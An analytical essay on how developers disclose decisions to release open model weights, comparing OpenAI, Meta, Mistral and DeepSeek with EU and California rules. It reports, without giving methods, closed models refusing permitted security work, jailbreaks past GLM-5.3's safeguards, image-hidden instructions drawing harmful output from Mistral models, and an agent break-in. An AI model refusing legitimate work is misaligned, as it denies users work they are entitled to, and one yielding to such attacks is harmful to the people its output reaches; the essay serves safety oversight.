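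The developer can also publish a safer version. Concordia found DeepSeek's August model substantially safer than the one from April, but people who prefer the weaker safeguards can keep using the April weights.

In cybersecurity, a late warning can also help possible victims. If software companies learn that GLM-5.3 is good at finding flaws, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own programs. Open models can be particularly useful for defensive work. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face used one to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because its questions about the attack set off the security filters on closed models. There is less that people can do quickly in response to a warning about biological risks.

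Outside findings may also influence the developer's next release. DeepSeek published its risk policy eight days after Concordia's report, and ChinaTechNews describes testing without hosted guardrails as central to the policy. The report probably didn't prompt the policy, which is 12 pages long and likely took more than eight days to prepare. But the policy would require DeepSeek to run this kind of test before it publishes the weights of its next model.

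A late finding can also make another release easier to approve, because DeepSeek's policy is to compare each new model with the strongest open one. When CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model in cybersecurity, it warned people about that model but also gave DeepSeek's evaluators a stronger one to compare against. A future DeepSeek model could be much better at hacking than V4 Pro and still get the lowest level, as long as it was weaker than GLM-5.3.

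## What the companies disclosed afterward

Someone outside a company who wants to judge its decision to release a model's weights needs answers to seven questions:

1. What did the tests find, including tests of versions without refusals?
2. Which results would have stopped the release, and when did the company set those cut-offs?
3. What did the internal reviewers recommend?
4. Did any of them disagree, and why?
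5. Who made the final decision?
6. Why did that person consider the remaining risk acceptable?
7. What has the company corrected since?

Companies publish test results more readily than other information about their release decisions, even though they have the best reason to withhold details of tests. An exact account of how to get dangerous answers from a model could help an attacker. Knowing which executive approved a release would help a rival very little, and knowing how a committee voted would not help anyone build a weapon.

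Reviewers who expect their objections to be published may write fewer of them down. A company could make this less likely by reporting how many reviewers objected, and why, without naming them.

### Five releases compared

"Unclear" in this table means that the company may have published the answer somewhere less prominent, kept it private, or never had one.

| Question | gpt-oss (2025) | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Inkling (2026) |
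|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Detailed, including malicious fine-tuning | Detailed, but no malicious fine-tuning described | Conclusions on severe risks, without scores | Benchmarks and refusal rates; red-team findings unclear | Conclusions by area, some scores |
| Cut-offs | One figure | Meta had not yet published a framework | General levels in Meta's framework | Unclear | Not settled, by the company's own account |
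| Reviewers' recommendation | A finding on capability, but no advice on release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dissent | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Final approver | Not named; the chief executive or a designee under the framework | Unclear | "A leadership team" under the framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reasons | Below "High", and little advance on other open models in biology | Low risk of helping attackers | No published assessment against the framework | Customers' control and cyber defence | Little added to what other open models offer |
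| Later corrections or additions | None known | None known | None known from Meta | Misuse seen on the hosted service | Reasons and testers' names, 16 days later |

OpenAI disclosed the most, and did so on the day it released gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI gave detailed evidence for its conclusions about risk but wrote little about what happened after the Safety Advisory Group's finding on capability. METR also asked OpenAI for thresholds, which OpenAI did not provide.

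The gaps in Meta's disclosures differed between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, it published a long paper with many results and concluded that the risk was low, but it had no public standard that defined "low". It had a public framework by the time it released Llama 4 in 2025. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta wrote that it had tested for help with weapons and that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but it gave no scores to support either statement.

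The Llama 4 release also shows why a company must identify the version it tested. At launch, Meta advertised a very high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Meta acknowledged in small print that it had earned the ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving Meta, that the team had "fudged" the benchmark results a little by using different models for different tests. These results concerned the model's usefulness, but a company could mislead readers about danger in the same way, by testing a less dangerous version than the one it releases.

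### What Mistral published about Large 4

Mistral has disclosed little about how it decides to release a model's weights.

When Mistral opened the hosted preview of Large 4, it wrote that security firms and state authorities would red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities before the company released the weights. This was sensible for an open release because a version with reduced moderation is closer to what an attacker would have after removing the model's refusals.

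The findings of that exercise would be more useful to a reader than anything else Mistral could publish. It is unclear what the testers found, which governments took part, or whether any of them could have objected to the release. Mistral had announced the timing of the release before the tests were finished. Franzen gave the planned date as 27 October, and the weights came out two days later. Such a short delay does not suggest that the testers had found something serious.

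In the release announcement, Mistral quoted Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does a lot of defence work, as saying that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting flaws in source code and cost less to run. This is a customer's opinion of the model's usefulness and doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker.

Mistral did publish refusal rates. They are averages over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets:

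| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

GLM-5.3 refused almost nine in ten of these requests, yet Anthropic's simple attacks usually got past its safeguards. Large 4 may be sturdier, but a high score on these prompts cannot establish that any model resists attacks.

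Mistral also published several measures of hacking ability. In the preview, Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. It scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it, the highest score of any model. Mistral said that several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

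On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair flaws, Large 4 scored 51% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57%. Mistral could have used these scores to argue that its release added little marginal risk, because anyone who wanted such a model for attacks already had a better one. Instead it presented them as selling points. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular". If Stock was right, the release gave attackers something new, and a company that makes this claim cannot easily also argue that its release adds no risk.

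Mistral's stated reasons for releasing the weights concerned customers. Stock told Nolan that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies worried about losing access to closed models. In June 2026, an American export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Once a model's weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access". He presented this as a benefit, but it also means that no one can cut off criminals' access.

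According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Mistral volunteered in its release announcement that it had seen some cyber misuse in live traffic and was adjusting its guardrails.

### What is missing from Mistral's record

Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework, named an approver or described a review body. It promised a framework in May 2024, when it, Meta, OpenAI and 13 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to publish, by a summit in Paris in February 2025, the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and how they would stay below them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to assign responsibility for these commitments inside the company and to tell the public how they were carrying them out, except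 where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit. If Mistral has not published one, it is about 22 months late. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, and none was Mistral's.

The most systematic check of Mistral's disclosures is Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025. CRFM is a research centre at Stanford University that scores AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Mistral scored 18, when the average company scored about 40. These are the indicators that bear most on a release decision:

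| Indicator | Score | What Stanford found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | 1 | Many benchmark results |
| Commitments to governments | 1 | The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice |
| List of risks considered | 0 | Only the categories that Mistral's moderation filter detects |
| Risk tests before release | 0 | No information |
| Outside testers before release | 0 | No information |
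| Stages of release | 0 | Hints, such as a mention of trial customers |
| Risk thresholds | 0 | No information |
| Body that reviews models before release | 0 | No information |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 0 | No information |

A score of zero means that Mistral did not disclose enough to earn the point, though it may still have had the policy or process. On several indicators, Stanford CRFM also gives the point to a company that says it has no such policy. Mistral earned three of its 18 points this way, because its terms of service forbid outsiders from testing its products for vulnerabilities. Stanford took this as a clear enough statement that Mistral offered no reward for finding flaws, no process for reporting them and no legal protection for researchers who look for them. Mistral had neither described a review body nor said that it had none.

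The scores are a year old and apply to Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not publish. Large 4 might score slightly higher, because Mistral has since published refusal rates and announced its red-teaming in advance. But the answers about a review body and whistleblowers concern the whole company, and nothing Mistral published about Large 4 seems to have changed them.

Mistral did promise to test its models in one area. Its *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to preventing its models from producing sexual material about children, and Stanford quotes a promise to stress-test them for this throughout development. Yet Euronews (2025) reported in May that Enkrypt AI had drawn harmful answers from two Mistral models by hiding instructions in images. Mistral may have tested those models and missed the problem, tested them only with text, or not tested them. Each explanation would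 call for a different remedy, and without published results outsiders can't tell which is right.

The name "model card" can mislead because companies use it for different kinds of document. OpenAI's model card is a report on risk. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes the card for Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model from April 2026, as covering the model's specifications, licence, prices and programming interface. The changes it recorded that August included new prices. A count of companies that publish model cards would include both OpenAI and Mistral, but on this description only OpenAI's card helps a reader judge a release.

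Someone at Mistral does safety work, since the company raised the refusal rate between the preview and the release, gave testers a less restricted model, and watched its traffic for misuse. It is much less certain that anyone there could stop a release. If someone could, Mistral would have good reason to say so, because saying so would do it no harm and would reassure the banks and governments it wants as customers. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody there has that power.

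### What Meta and DeepSeek promise to publish

In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to disclose much more than it published about Llama 4. It says it will publish a "preparedness report" for every release of a frontier model, open or closed. For each area of risk, the report is to give the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for deploying. It will also describe how much time and access the evaluators had, any known problems that could make the tests misleading, and the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy. Meta may remove trade secrets, but promises to explain why as far as it safely can.

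That would answer most of the seven questions, but Meta does not promise to report dissent. The report is due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could be some time after people have downloaded the weights.

Meta promised to update its assessment when it opens a closed model, but it is unclear whether it has yet done so. The charts in Mistral's October announcement include a model called Muse Spark Open, apparently a downloadable version of Meta's Muse Spark. If so, Meta should have updated its assessment, though it could argue that the model is too weak to count as frontier AI. Muse Spark Open scored 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 41% for Large 4.

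According to 程, DeepSeek promised in its policy of 3 December 2026 to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the areas of risk covered, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give its reasons for releasing the model. The card will also describe the training data and the model's known limitations. DeepSeek will add a technical report where appropriate. After a release, it will follow public research on the model and accept reports of problems.

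According to 程's list, the required contents do not include the level DeepSeek assigned to the model or how the ethics committee voted. A reader might therefore learn DeepSeek's reasons but not that the model had needed special approval.

DeepSeek does not appear to have released any model weights since it published the policy, so its promise has not yet been tested. Anyone will be able to check whether its next model card includes the statement.

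### Which models European law covers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations have transparency and copyright duties. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

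A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation requirements, but the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models therefore still have safety duties when they publish the weights.

Large 4 is probably above the higher threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen reported that this took about two months. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, about 40% of its usual peak, the total was:

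3,800 chips × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

At half that efficiency the model would be at the threshold, so the estimate is inconclusive. Mistral could also argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The table gives similar estimates for the other releases. The figure for Llama 4 Scout assumes six operations per active weight for each piece of text or image Meta trained it on, with 17 billion active weights and about 40 trillion pieces.

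| Model | Operations in training | EU safety duties | California's duty to report on a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25, according to Meta | Yes, but only from August 2027 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | About 4 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |
| Inkling | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

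The 2027 date applies because the AI Act gives developers two extra years to comply for models they released before August 2025. OpenAI probably didn't have to give the EU a safety report for gpt-oss, the release with the fullest public record.

### What the Code asks for

The AI Act is vague about how a developer should assess systemic risk, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that follows it has a straightforward way to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI and Mistral signed the code. Meta had declined as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

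The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
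- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The company must update the report if its justification no longer holds, for instance because testing methods have improved, and must record what it changed and why. The report and the framework that each signatory also gives the AI Office would together answer six of the seven questions, at least in part. The Code does not explicitly require companies to report whether anyone disagreed.

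Signatories must also divide responsibility for risk among their staff. The European Commission presumes a company has done this properly if a board committee oversees risk, the executives who run research and products manage it, a different executive monitors it, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks the arrangement for the board. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Meta's arrangement would not easily fit this pattern, because its Chief AI Officer is responsible for both.

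The timing suits hosted models better than open ones. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company does not need its approval. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. By then, people may already have copied an open model's weights.

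### What stays confidential in Europe

The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, and must keep trade secrets and other business information confidential. A signatory has to give the public only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information, and none is required for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable model the signatory has already assessed.

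The European Commission may therefore have a complete Model Report for Large 4, including Mistral's thresholds, its red-team findings and an account of who decided. It has one if Large 4 is above the systemic-risk threshold and Mistral has kept its promise as a signatory. Outsiders cannot check whether the report exists, but the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show whether the reporting duty applies to Large 4.

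### Enforcement in Europe

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, between the releases of Inkling and Large 4. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

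It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a case about any open-weight model. The Commission may not have enough staff to examine many of them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

### California's transparency law

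California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some whistleblowers. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Meta meet the revenue test. Mistral has probably not trained a model above the computing threshold.

The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so it covers open weights. Companies can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind of material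 they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

California thus requires developers to publish a document, whereas the European Code mainly requires one for the regulator. But the Californian report can be much less detailed and need not say who approved the release or mention dissent.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a covered company's published claims are somewhat better evidence than they used to be. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it is unclear whether any case has involved an open-weight model.

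The computing threshold is the main limit on required disclosure for open releases. A company may have to publish a framework because it has a much larger closed model, yet not have to publish a report on the smaller model whose weights it releases. Gpt-oss-120b would have needed about 30 times as much computing to require a report.
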